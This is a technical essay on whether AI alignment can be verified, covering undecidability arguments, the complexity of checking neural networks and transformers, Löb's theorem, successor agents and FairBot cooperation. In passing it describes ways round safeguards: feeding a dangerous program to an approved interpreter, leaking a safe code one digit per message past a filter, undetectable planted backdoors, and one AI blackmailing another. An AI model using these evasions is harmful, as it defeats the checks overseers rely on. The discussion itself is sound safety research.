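The paper by Alfonseca and colleagues drew a lot of press coverage, some of which presented it as proof that safe superintelligence is impossible. The following month, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published a reply, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It traces the core of the argument to Rice and objects that the argument is about arbitrary programs, whereas engineers study particular ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, we can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers have also proved that an operating system works as specified.

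CSER recognised that Alfonseca and colleagues tried to close this gap by assuming that a superintelligence can run any program. It replied that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. The problems we want solved aren't arbitrary, so the AI could choose programs that are likely to finish and to help. CSER also accepted that a complex AI may have unintended consequences that are hard to predict in practice, and called this a great potential source of risk.

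Alfonseca and colleagues had already rejected restricting the programs. They say that formal verification (proving mathematically that a program meets its specification) works only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, such as those for scheduling trains. A superintelligence would have a general-purpose programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. They argue that it would need all of these to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, so the restrictions that make verification possible would make the superintelligence useless.

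This answer confuses the programming language with the program. The warehouse program from the beginning of this report could be written in any general-purpose language, and it accepts every endless sequence of orders, but a two-sentence proof shows that its stock never falls below zero. A powerful language lets people write programs that nobody can analyse, but not every program in it is like that. Rich input doesn't make a program impossible to analyse either, because one proof can cover infinitely many inputs.

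A search through small Turing machines turned up Antihydra, which nobody designed to be difficult, so CSER's claim that writing a program with an unpredictable outcome takes deliberate effort is too optimistic. Most small programs are easy, though. Pérez-Acle tested all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a simple language, using methods that give a verdict only when they can prove it. For the rule against the forbidden operation, these methods settled 98.2% of the programs without a mistake. Such short programs are weak evidence about the ones a capable AI would write, but the result shows that an undecidable question can be easy in nearly all the cases someone checks.

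Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) draw a much stronger conclusion in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*. They argue from the halting problem and Gödel's theorem that sufficiently general AI systems will inevitably be misaligned, and propose letting differently misaligned systems keep each other in check. But undecidability means only that no single method can correctly tell, for every agent, whether it conforms. This would be true even if every agent ever built behaved perfectly. The computer with a screen and no connection to the safe is as general as a computer can be, yet it never breaks the rule.

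### Agents that run code they find or write

CSER's suggestion is harder to follow for an agent whose job includes running programs. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, model current AI agents as a fixed language model connected to a computer. The language model takes its notes as input and outputs a request to run a program, the result goes into the notes, and the cycle repeats. They call a run unsafe if the agent ever requests a program that does the same thing as a known dangerous one.

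One of their agents runs a general-purpose tool on whatever the user sends and, if the tool finishes, runs a dangerous program. It works like HaltHarm, except that the agent is fixed and only the input changes. No program can decide for every input whether this agent will be unsafe, so undecidability remains even if engineers study only particular programs. But the agent clearly doesn't conform on every input, so a sensible company would reject it. The result would matter to someone who wanted to keep the agent and block only the dangerous inputs.

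Franco and Gershenson show that restricting an agent to an approved list of tools fails as a precaution if the list includes an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. The agent can request the approved interpreter and pass the dangerous program to it as data. A list of banned programs fails too, because every program has infinitely many variants that do the same thing.

Allowing only tools that always finish removes the problem for this agent, but not for all agents. If an agent's notes can grow without limit, it can run an arbitrary program by itself, a little further in each cycle, and do something dangerous if the program halts. To rule out arbitrary programs, designers would also have to make the agent's memory finite, as it is on real computers.

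But we can let an agent run arbitrary code and still prove that it never opens the safe. One way is to run the code on a computer with no access to the safe and fit the safe with a lock that only the owner's key opens. The proof then follows from how the lock works, and we don't have to predict what the code will do. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen conclude that their theorems rule out "ethical governors", devices that keep a robot from acting unethically while it runs. That conclusion is too strong for rules like "never open the safe", because the lock doesn't have to determine whether the agent would have opened the safe without it.

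A lock can block a forbidden act only if it can detect the act as it happens, and nobody knows how to build a lock that enforces "never harm humans". Isolating the code from other machines isn't enough if people read its output. Franco and Gershenson compare a person who follows a chatbot's instructions to an interpreter, because the person receives the dangerous program as text and carries it out.

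The agent could instead run only code that comes with a proof that it obeys the rule. This works for any rule that people can state exactly, and the agent can still write its own programs if it proves each one safe before running it. Pérez-Acle's results imply that it must reject infinitely many harmless programs. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a general system couldn't do without these programs, but neither their theorem nor Rice's shows that it would need any of them. So if its designers accept the restriction, an agent that runs code it finds or writes can avoid having to decide whether arbitrary programs are safe. Most current agents don't work this way. Franco and Gershenson describe agents that write and run code, browse the web and send messages, mostly without direct human supervision, while their developers rely on simple tests, filters, and lists of approved and banned tools.

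## Checking agents that run on finite machines

The proofs of undecidability rely on programs with no limit on memory, but real computers have finite memory. A computer with M bits of memory has 2^M possible states. If it gets no new input, its current state determines everything it does next. If it is still running after 2^M steps, it has been in some state twice, so it will repeat a cycle forever. To find out whether it ever opens the safe, we can run it for 2^M steps and watch.

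In an earlier paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues argue that this is little help because checking any computer takes a much bigger one. The checker does need more memory, since otherwise the computer could run the checker and do the opposite of what it predicts, like the agents that run their own verifier. But about twice the memory is enough. To check a machine with M bits of memory, the checker needs M bits for a copy of the machine and M bits to count its steps. The real obstacle is time, because a computer with just one megabit of memory, far less than a phone has, may take 2^1,000,000 steps to repeat a state. Melo and colleagues suggest 2^80 as a tractable limit.

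### Trying every input

Some agents, such as image classifiers, always finish after a fixed amount of work. We can check such an agent by running it on every possible input, which takes 2^L runs for inputs of L bits. At 8 bits per character, a 34-character prompt has 272 bits, so checking every prompt of that length would take 2^272 runs, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A one-page prompt of 3,000 characters would require 2^24,000 runs, or about 10^7,225.

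Exhaustive checking is realistic when there are few possible inputs. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, planted secrets in language models and tested every prompt in sets of 4,096 for leaks. In 30 cases at least one prompt produced a leak, and testing only 256 randomly chosen prompts would have missed every leak in about 41% of those cases. In one of 48 cases with fine-tuned models, running the prompts in batches gave a different verdict from running them one at a time, so even an exhaustive check covers only the way the tester ran the model.

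### How the difficulty grows

A method might check an agent without trying every input. Complexity theory studies how the time or memory such methods need grows with the length of the question. NP-complete problems are the hardest problems whose solutions a program can check quickly. PSPACE contains the problems that need only a polynomial amount of memory. EXPSPACE allows an exponential amount, so each extra symbol in the question may double the memory the program needs.

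Deciding whether a program with M bits of memory ever opens the safe is PSPACE-complete. The question is easier if the agent always finishes quickly and the length of its inputs is limited, because running the agent once on a bad input proves a violation, although finding that input may still be hard. This puts conformity in coNP, the class of problems in which every "no" answer has evidence that a program can check quickly.

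An agent may conform without there being a short proof that it does. Feng and Stiller show that, unless NP equals coNP, no system of short, quickly checkable certificates can cover every model that keeps its secret. The rule "never open the safe" had a similar asymmetry on machines with unlimited memory.

In late November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a few hours apart. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP and concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain polynomials. P versus NP itself was still open, as 新智元 reported in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. By contrast, the hardest problems in EXPSPACE provably have no polynomial-time solution.

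### Networks of simple units

Many neural networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) considered rules of the form "if the inputs satisfy these linear inequalities, the outputs satisfy those". They proved that deciding whether any input breaks such a rule is NP-complete.

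The proof turns a puzzle into a network. Take the earlier puzzle with 50 switches and 200 rules, each of which lists positions for three switches and requires at least one of them. Each switch becomes an input x between 0 (off) and 1 (on). Suppose a rule lists switch 3 on, switch 8 on and switch 20 off. One unit is enough to compute

1 − max(0, 1 − x₃ − x₈ − (1 − x₂₀))

which is 1 if at least one of the three switches is in its listed position and 0 if none is. For each switch, another unit is used to compute x − max(0, 2x − 1), which is 0 if x is exactly 0 or 1 and positive in between. The network adds up the 200 values for the rules and subtracts the 50 values for the switches. Its output reaches 200 only if every switch is fully on or off and every rule is satisfied. The network therefore conforms to the specification "The output stays below 200" exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

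(Katz and colleagues' own version has a gap, because the units that should keep each input close to 0 or 1 also let 1/2 through. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange published a repaired proof in 2021.)

In the same paper, Katz and colleagues checked 45 networks from a prototype system that warns drones about other aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, and each unit could be on or off, so there were 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. Their program, Reluplex, could skip almost all of them. It proved that 42 of the networks never report "clear of conflict" in certain situations where another aircraft is directly ahead, taking about 11 minutes per network on average. Proving another rule took 50 hours and about 550,000 case distinctions, and five checks timed out. So an NP-complete problem can still be manageable in many of the cases that engineers care about.

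### Transformers

Verifiers for networks like these are now practical, according to *Vertex-Softmax* (2026), but transformers, the networks behind current language models, are much harder to verify. The distinctive part of a transformer is attention, which lets each position in a text use information from other positions.

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, study unique-hard-attention transformers, a simplified kind in which each position in an attention layer takes information from a single other position. The softmax attention in ordinary language models mixes information from many positions. Unique-hard-attention transformers read a text of any length and accept or reject it. Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether two of them accept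 the same texts. If we read "accept" as "open the safe", the first problem is a conformity question, namely whether any text makes the transformer open the safe.

The proof uses transformers that check long lists of numbers. In a text such as 0000a#0001b#0010a#..., each letter has a binary number in front of it. At each #, the transformer looks back at the previous # and checks that the number has gone up by one. With n digits instead of four, a fairly small transformer can require a list of 2^n entries. It can also use the numbers as column labels and compare each entry with the one in the same column of the previous row. This is enough to check the complete record of a run on a computer with 2^n memory cells, with one row for each step. The transformer accepts some text exactly when that run ends successfully, so deciding whether the transformer accepts any text is at least as hard as deciding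 whether the run ends successfully.

If the computer counts through every number that fits in its memory, the shortest text that the transformer accepts has at least 2^(2^n) symbols. For n = 10 that is about 10^308. Nobody could write a text that long, so a safe that opens only for such a text will never open. Bergsträßer and colleagues point out that their proof requires transformers that encode large counters. They show that one restricted class is easier to check, and suggest looking for other classes that can't encode such counters.

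Limiting the length of the text makes the problem easier. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied transformers that read a text and give one verdict. With no limit on the length of the text or the precision of the arithmetic, no program can decide in general whether such a transformer accepts any text. With a limit on the length, the problem is NP-complete if we count the space for the longest permitted text as part of the question. If we write the limit in digits, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete, because a limit of 1,000,000 takes only seven digits and the text can therefore be exponentially longer than the question. NEXPTIME-complete roughly means that even checking a proposed solution may take exponential time. For a particular model and limit, the work is the same either way.

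How hard a model is to check also depends on its structure. Feng and Stiller proved that certifying that no permitted prompt makes a model leak is coNP-complete in general, but takes only polynomial time for a certain class of attention models. In these models, each position first attends to only a few neighbours, and a single attention step then combines the whole text to choose between two possible outputs. With two attention steps over the whole text, the problem is coNP-complete again.

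### Safety requirements and the worst case

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) applies the same kind of argument to safety requirements. Its agents are policies that can compute any logical formula on m input bits. For any such formula, we can construct a policy that acts safely on inputs that make the formula true and unsafely on inputs that make it false. This policy is safe on every input exactly when the formula is always true. Deciding whether a formula is always true is a standard coNP-complete problem.

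Yao adds that verification remains hard if we tolerate some errors, but the theorem covers only error rates below 1/2^m, where 2^m is the number of possible inputs. A single bad input already exceeds any such rate, so this is the same as tolerating no errors. Yao expects society to demand failure rates of at most one in a billion from powerful AI, and says verification is intractable at such rates. But the theorem covers a tolerance of one in a billion only if m is at most 29, and a computer can try all of the resulting inputs, which number at most 537 million.

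| Source | Agents | Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues | ReLU networks | Does any input break a linear rule? | NP-complete |
| Sälzer and colleagues | Transformer encoders with a limit on text length | Does it accept any text? | NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete |
| Bergsträßer and colleagues | Unique-hard-attention transformers, texts of any length | Does it accept any text? Do two accept the same texts? | EXPSPACE-complete |
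| Feng and Stiller | Fast programs without randomness, prompts of limited length | Does every prompt keep the secret? | coNP-complete |
| Yao | Policies that can compute any formula on m bits | Is every output safe? | coNP-complete |

Each row gives the worst-case difficulty of an infinite family of questions, so it doesn't show that a given trained model is hard to check. The hard cases in the proofs are networks built to encode a puzzle, and nobody has shown that ordinary training produces networks like that.

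A hostile developer could deliberately produce a model that is hard to check. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. Hardness results are therefore more worrying for anyone who must check models from suppliers they don't trust.

Yao defends worst-case analysis by arguing that a capable AI searches for edge cases, so it will run into rare inputs more often than chance would suggest. This is a good reason to require safe behaviour on every input. But coNP-completeness is about the agents that are hardest to verify, and an agent's skill at finding unusual inputs doesn't make it one of them.

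### Agarwal's two barriers

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast at once if alignment means behaving correctly on an unlimited range of inputs. A verifier can have any two of these properties. For instance, an exact solver for small networks is sound and complete but may take exponential time.

The semantic barrier, one of Agarwal's two arguments, is about computation. For ReLU networks, it relies on Katz and colleagues' theorem, so it assumes that P and NP are different. For systems that can run any program, it relies on Rice's theorem. Agarwal notes that language models with a fixed context window and finite precision can't run every program, so only the NP argument applies to them. That argument works for some rules, but Agarwal claims it for every non-trivial alignment property, and there is no counterpart to Rice's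 theorem showing that every non-trivial property is NP-hard to check. For example, "the output is at least 0 when every input is 0" is a non-trivial rule, but running the network once is enough to check it.

The other argument, the statistical barrier, is that a fast verifier can try only a limited number of inputs, and an aligned system and a misaligned one may behave identically on all of them. A sound verifier then has to reject both, so it isn't complete.

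Agarwal's example is a system with a single parameter θ. It takes a number x between 0 and 1, and outputs 1 if x is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the inputs, so θ must be at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 isn't, but they differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. A verifier that tests 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 gets 1 every time from both systems.

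But Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that takes the system itself, so a verifier can read θ and compare it with 0.05 without trying any inputs. This verifier is sound and complete, and it is extremely fast by Agarwal's measure, which is relative to the size of the system's parameters. The example is meant to show that no such verifier exists. The proof works only for verifiers that can query the system but can't inspect its internals.

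Even with queries alone, a verifier can do much better than the example suggests. A single query at x = 0.05 returns 1 if θ is below 0.05 and 0 otherwise, which gives the right verdict for every system except one with θ exactly 0.05. Agarwal also proves that any sound verifier with n queries may wrongly reject all aligned systems in a range of width at least 1/(2(n + 1)). But after the verifier has chosen its queries, the proof puts the line between aligned and misaligned systems in a gap between them, so it covers only verifiers that don't know the specification.

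The same mistake undermines Agarwal's claim that the statistical barrier would remain even if P equalled NP. In that case, a fast program could read a ReLU network's weights and decide exactly whether the network obeys a linear rule on infinitely many inputs. The program would make no queries, so an argument about the number of queries couldn't rule it out.

Agarwal offers an experiment as confirmation. A small network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs should output at least 0.5 everywhere on a square of inputs. A fast method that calculates a guaranteed lower bound on the output over a whole region could certify 49% of the square but not 64% or more. It failed because its bounds are loose. The number of queries played no part, since the method doesn't try individual inputs. An exact check would be easy, because the 32 units divide the square into at most 529 pieces, and the output is linear on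 each piece, so its lowest value there is at a corner.

The statistical barrier applies to outside testers who can send prompts to a model but can't see its weights. In practice it also affects developers, since nobody can yet read a large language model's parameters the way a verifier can read θ, though better methods for analysing weights could change that. If P ≠ NP, the semantic barrier alone is still enough to establish Agarwal's overall conclusion for ReLU networks and linear rules.

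### From a model to an agent in a loop

A language model with a fixed context window, which is the longest text it can take in at once, does a limited amount of work for each token (a word or part of a word), so each step always finishes. Melo and colleagues point out that the model is not guaranteed to produce the token that ends its answer, so developers cut it off after a fixed number of tokens. An agent calls the model repeatedly in an outer loop, which may have no limit.

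If an agent remembers only what is in its context window, receives no outside input and makes no random choices, it must eventually stop or repeat itself. This may change once it can write to outside memory. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers with softmax attention can carry out any computation by writing out intermediate steps, if there is no limit on how much they write. A model with a small context window can keep those steps in files, since a Turing machine reads only one square of its tape at a time.

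Suppose an agent follows the Antihydra loop, stores h and c in files, and opens the safe if c reaches −1. Each call to the model updates a few digits and finishes quickly. With unlimited storage, nobody knows whether the agent would ever open the safe. But h grows by about half in every round, so it would fill a one-terabyte disk after about 14 trillion rounds. That is about fifty times as many rounds as people have already run, so we may be able to settle the question for this disk by running the loop until the disk is full.

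The undecidability theorems don't strictly apply to an agent with a fixed amount of storage, but the checking methods that finite storage makes possible are usually far too slow to use. One method is to run the agent until it repeats a state, but a terabyte disk has 2^(8 × 10^12) possible states, so waiting for a repeat is hopeless. Some agents also don't have a fixed amount of storage, because they can rent more when they run out.

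Melo and colleagues recommend building in a counter that stops the agent after a fixed number of steps. If each step and each input is also limited in size, the number of possible runs is finite, though it may still be far too large to check. Checking each output separately isn't enough, because an agent can break a rule over several steps. Suppose a filter blocks every message that contains a safe's four-digit code. The agent can send one digit in each of four messages, and the filter will approve all of them.

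### What Großmann concludes from the hardness results

Großmann cites Katz, Bergsträßer, Agarwal and Yao to support the claim that alignment isn't solvable even when people have agreed on a concrete target. But Großmann interprets their worst-case results more carefully than that, as limiting the prospects for a general procedure that certifies alignment in open-ended conditions. The results don't make every restricted system or property hard to verify. This interpretation is right if the procedure has to be fast and correct for every model, and if P and NP are different. A developer who needs to certify only one model may still succeed, and can choose one that is easy to check.

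Großmann also argues that approximate alignment may not be enough, because even rare failures add up when people use a system millions of times. In Yao's example, an agent that makes 1,000 decisions a second and fails once in a billion decisions fails about every 11.6 days. That is a strong reason to want a proof when a single failure would be a disaster, but how hard the proof would be to find is a separate question.

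The claim that alignment isn't solvable therefore depends mostly on Großmann's other arguments, such as that monitors miss some harmful behaviour and that training rewards an imperfect stand-in for what people want. These are serious problems for a broad target like "never harm humans". But Großmann accepts that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions. "Never open the safe" can be one of them if the safe has a lock the agent can't open, even when the agent is too complicated for anyone to analyse.

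## Agents that reason about their own values and each other's

An agent may need to work out what its own specification implies, because a good plan can depend on what the agent will do later. To replace its own software or make a deal with another agent, it also has to predict a program that may be as complicated as itself.

### Forecasting one's own decision

Suppose an agent is programmed to read a forecast of whether it will open a safe and then do the opposite. Every forecast it reads will be wrong, even if the forecaster knows the agent's whole program and has unlimited computing power. The same forecaster could be right every time if the agent didn't see the forecast before acting, or if its program ignored forecasts.

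Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, argues that deciders in general can't foresee their own decisions, whether or not they are contrary. Lloyd assumes that a decider is a physical system that a computer could in principle simulate, and that it answers yes or no. If it can take as long as it likes, predicting whether it ever answers is the halting problem. Lloyd therefore adds a deadline, after which silence counts as a no. (A dog that hasn't decided to flee in time has to fight.)

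The proof of the time hierarchy theorem then applies to decisions. No program can correctly predict every decider's answer well before the deadline, because a decider could run that program on the decider's own description and give the opposite answer.

Lloyd concludes that a decider can't know its decision beforehand without in effect simulating the whole process of making it. The argument proves only that every general method of predicting decisions is too slow for some deciders, so a particular decision may still have a shortcut. Lloyd describes studying the menu for a long time at a restaurant in Santa Fe and always ordering the same dish, while Lloyd's wife knew all along what it would be.

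An agent can also know that its decision will conform to its value specification without knowing what the decision will be. A chess program has to search before it can choose its next move, but its programmers can prove in advance that the move will be legal. For questions about values, this kind of knowledge is often enough. However, an agent that tries to gain this knowledge by reasoning about its own proofs runs into a different limit.

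### Löb's theorem

An agent that acts on proofs would presumably want to rely on the principle "if my axioms prove a statement, then it is true". In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that an agent can almost never prove this principle from those axioms.

Let S be a set of axioms that a program can list and that includes Peano arithmetic, and let φ be any statement. Löb's theorem is that if S proves "if S proves φ, then φ", then S proves φ. So unless S proves φ, S cannot prove that φ would be true if S proved it.

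We can derive this from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose S proves "if S proves φ, then φ".

1. Add to S the assumption that φ is false. The enlarged system proves that S does not prove φ.
2. Adding "φ is false" to S leads to a contradiction exactly when S proves φ. So in proving that S does not prove φ, the enlarged system proves its own consistency.
3. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that. So adding "φ is false" to S does lead to a contradiction, which means that S proves φ.

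Conversely, *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that Gödel's theorem is a special case of Löb's. If φ is "0 = 1", Löb's theorem implies that S can prove its own consistency only if it also proves that 0 = 1.

### Approving a successor

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) study agents that build other agents much like themselves. Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove from the axioms S that the act is harmless. To build a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms but runs on a faster computer, the agent must first prove that whatever the successor does will be harmless, because building it is itself an act.

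The agent knows that the successor will act only after proving from S that the act is harmless. To conclude that the act is harmless, the agent also needs the step "if S proves that this act is harmless, then it is harmless" for every act the successor might consider. By Löb's theorem, S proves this step only for acts that it already proves harmless. If S proved the step for every act, it would therefore prove every act harmless, including the harmful ones. So an agent with sound axioms can't approve the successor in this way, even though the successor follows the same rule as the agent. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

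The agent can't get around this by checking the successor's acts one at a time. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that if the agent could work out in advance what the successor would do in every situation, the successor wouldn't be smarter than the agent. Their term for reasoning about a smarter agent without predicting each of its actions is Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

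The obstacle arises only when the case for the successor depends on trusting the successor's own proofs. An agent can approve the warehouse program because the proof that stock never falls below zero doesn't refer to anything the program believes or proves.

Researchers have suggested several ways around the obstacle, and each has a cost.

**Weaker successors.** Let S₁ be S plus every statement of the form "if S proves φ, then φ". An agent that uses S₁ has the missing step, so it can approve a successor that uses S, but that successor can't approve another agent that uses S. If we repeat the construction ten times, the resulting agent can have a line of ten successors, the last of which can't approve anyone. Each successor has weaker axioms than the one before, so an agent meant to improve itself would get worse at proving things with every generation.

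*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only that an agent approximately trust its successor over a fixed period, not that it prove the successor reasons correctly. This gives no protection against harm that the successor causes after the period ends.

Löb's theorem is about proof, but an agent can be 99.9% confident in a successor without proving anything. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time. An agent that uses logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved statements, also comes to trust its own later beliefs in a certain sense. But Soares and Fallenstein report that many of the same paradoxes return in early probabilistic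 logics. Small doubts also add up. If each of 1,000 successors independently has a 0.1% chance of being faulty, the chance that all of them are sound is only about 37%.

Designers can also use a fixed checker, so that the agent doesn't decide what counts as a proof. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes an agent that proves theorems and rewrites its own tools and working methods. A proof counts only if a trusted copy of Lean, a proof checker, accepts it, so the agent never has to show that its next version reasons well. The designers still need their own reasons to trust Lean, and they need an exact statement for it to check. Lean can check a proof that a program never opens the safe, but it can't check that an act is harmless until somebody has defined harm exactly.

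This last approach seems the most practical for an agent with a narrow specification. The agent then can't justify its checker, but people who build verifiers don't use their axioms to prove those same axioms consistent either.

### Changes that come with a proof

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita argues that an agent that keeps changing itself can't have a lasting guarantee of safety. Gumbau Mezquita models self-modification as a fixed procedure that turns any program into its next version. The new version's behaviour can depend only on the old version's behaviour. A change preserves a program's safety status if both versions are safe or both are unsafe.

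Gumbau Mezquita considers a procedure that changes programs, and proves that no algorithm can tell for every program whether the change preserves its status as safe or unsafe. The proof assumes that a program that never answers anything counts as unsafe and stays unsafe after the change, and that the procedure makes at least one safe program unsafe. It applies Rice's theorem to the property "this program has the same status after the change".

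The theorem is correct, but Gumbau Mezquita is wrong to infer from it that, even if we know the current version is safe, no algorithm can decide whether the next one will be. In the paper's own example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the procedure replaces each program with one that answers at most the input 0. The next version is therefore never safe, so if we know that the current version is safe, we also know that the change will make it unsafe. The undecidable part is whether the current version is safe.

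The inference does hold for some other procedures. Suppose an agent will switch tomorrow to a second routine in its program, which could be any routine at all. Knowing that today's routine is safe doesn't help determine whether tomorrow's is, so the problem is as hard as checking an arbitrary program.

But an agent can limit which changes it accepts. Suppose the warehouse program rewrites itself every week to increase the number of units it adds to stock after refusing an order, from 20 in the first week to 21 in the second, and so on. Its behaviour keeps changing, but the original proof covers every version because the proof doesn't depend on how much the program adds. This contradicts Gumbau Mezquita's claim that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate.

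More generally, an agent can limit itself to changes that come with a proof. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, rewrites any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) calls this a proof-carrying gate. The paper also proves that no procedure can correctly identify every improvement, but the Gödel machine needs to find only some improvements that it can prove. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that proof-carrying code is possible and describes it as giving up generality, which is fair because such an agent has to pass up some good changes.

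The Löbian obstacle can return if the agent wants to replace the part of itself that checks proofs. To show that a new checker will approve only harmless changes, the agent would have to show that the proofs the new checker accepts are correct. But it could instead prove the weaker claim that the new checker accepts only proofs the old one would also have accepted. The agent could then speed up its checker as often as it liked, but could never move to stronger axioms.

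Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second AI couldn't solve the problem by supervising the first. A weaker supervisor would see only a finite part of the first AI's behaviour, and an equally capable one would itself need supervision. The argument leaves out supervisors that check proofs. A small, fixed program can confirm a proof about infinitely many inputs, even if finding the proof required a far more capable agent.

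### Whether reading source code is useless

An agent may also want to know how another agent will behave before agreeing to cooperate. If both are programs, they can exchange source code.

Many thought experiments assume that one AI can read another's code and find out how it makes decisions. An online forum post, *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much*, questions this assumption. Rice's theorem implies that no program can do this reliably for every possible program, and the post adds that an agent couldn't even do it for its own code. It suggests that this might prevent one AI from blackmailing another, since the blackmailer couldn't tell whether its victim was the kind of agent that gives in.

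People who replied, among them a co-author of CSER's response to Alfonseca and colleagues, made the same point as that response, that Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. One person mentioned that languages such as Coq accept a program only if it is sure to finish, so programmers who use them rely on machine-generated proofs of halting all the time. (Another reply rejected Turing's proof altogether, which is simply a mistake.)

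The replies are right, but they leave out the other agent's incentives. An agent that benefits from others' trust has a reason to be easy to analyse, and its designers can write it in a restricted language or attach a proof of how it behaves. An agent that wants to hide its intentions can make its code unreadable. The agent reading the code can refuse to deal with any agent whose behaviour it can't prove. Undecidability then makes it miss some good deals but doesn't expose it to bad ones.

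### How two FairBots cooperate

The standard test for this idea is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

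Suppose the players submit programs that read each other's code before choosing whether to cooperate. One such program cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Two copies would cooperate, and neither player could gain by submitting a different program. But adding a comment to one copy would make both defect. A program could instead run its opponent to see what it does, but if the opponent did the same, the two simulations would go on forever.

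Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study a program called FairBot. It searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if there is one, and otherwise defects. As long as PA proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates.

A FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent does. Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots will cooperate with each other, even if they are written in different languages. This isn't obvious, since mutual defection seems as consistent with their rule as mutual cooperation.

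1. Red's code makes it cooperate if PA proves that Blue cooperates, and Blue's code makes it cooperate if PA proves that Red cooperates. PA can prove both of these facts from the code.
2. Let φ be the statement "Red and Blue both cooperate". If PA proves φ, then it proves each half of φ. Both programs then have the proof they are looking for, so both cooperate, and φ is true.
3. Step 2 is itself a short proof in PA of "if PA proves φ, then φ". By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves φ.

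So the proof exists, both programs find it, and they cooperate.

The theorem that stops an agent from approving its successor also makes cooperation possible here. The agent needed the principle "if it is provable, it is true" for every act its successor might consider, whereas the FairBots need it for only one statement, and their code makes that implication true.

FairBot can also act without knowing its opponent's values, because it needs only a proof about one action in one situation. Such a proof may be much easier to find than a complete account of what the opponent wants.

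FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could score 5 by defecting. To fix this, Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against the unconditional cooperator. The extra proof requires a stronger system, PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. FairBot defects against a constant defector because there is no proof that the defector will cooperate, and PA can't prove that no such proof exists without assuming its own consistency.

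### Searching for proofs with a time limit

FairBot as described may never finish running, because a search for a proof that doesn't exist can go on forever. Andrew Critch fixed this in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) with a version that searches only for proofs up to some length k and defects if it finds none.

Two of the limited FairBots still cooperate if the limit k is large enough. A proof that wrote out Blue's search for a proof about Red's search, and so on, would soon exceed the limit. But Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and the proof it provides refers to k as a number instead of writing out the searches. Writing that number takes only about log k digits, so as k increases, the proof grows much more slowly than the limit and eventually fits within it.

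This shows that cooperation is possible for programs that always finish, but trying every text of up to k characters would take far too long for any useful k. A real agent would need a faster way to find proofs.

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) used Lean to check the theory of these limited programs. They also settled an open problem about what happens when the limited FairBot meets CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects.

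Their proof system treats the words "cooperate" and "defect" the same way, so exchanging them throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Exchanging them in FairBot's code turns it into CupodBot, and vice versa. The two bots must therefore make opposite moves when they play each other. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the limit.

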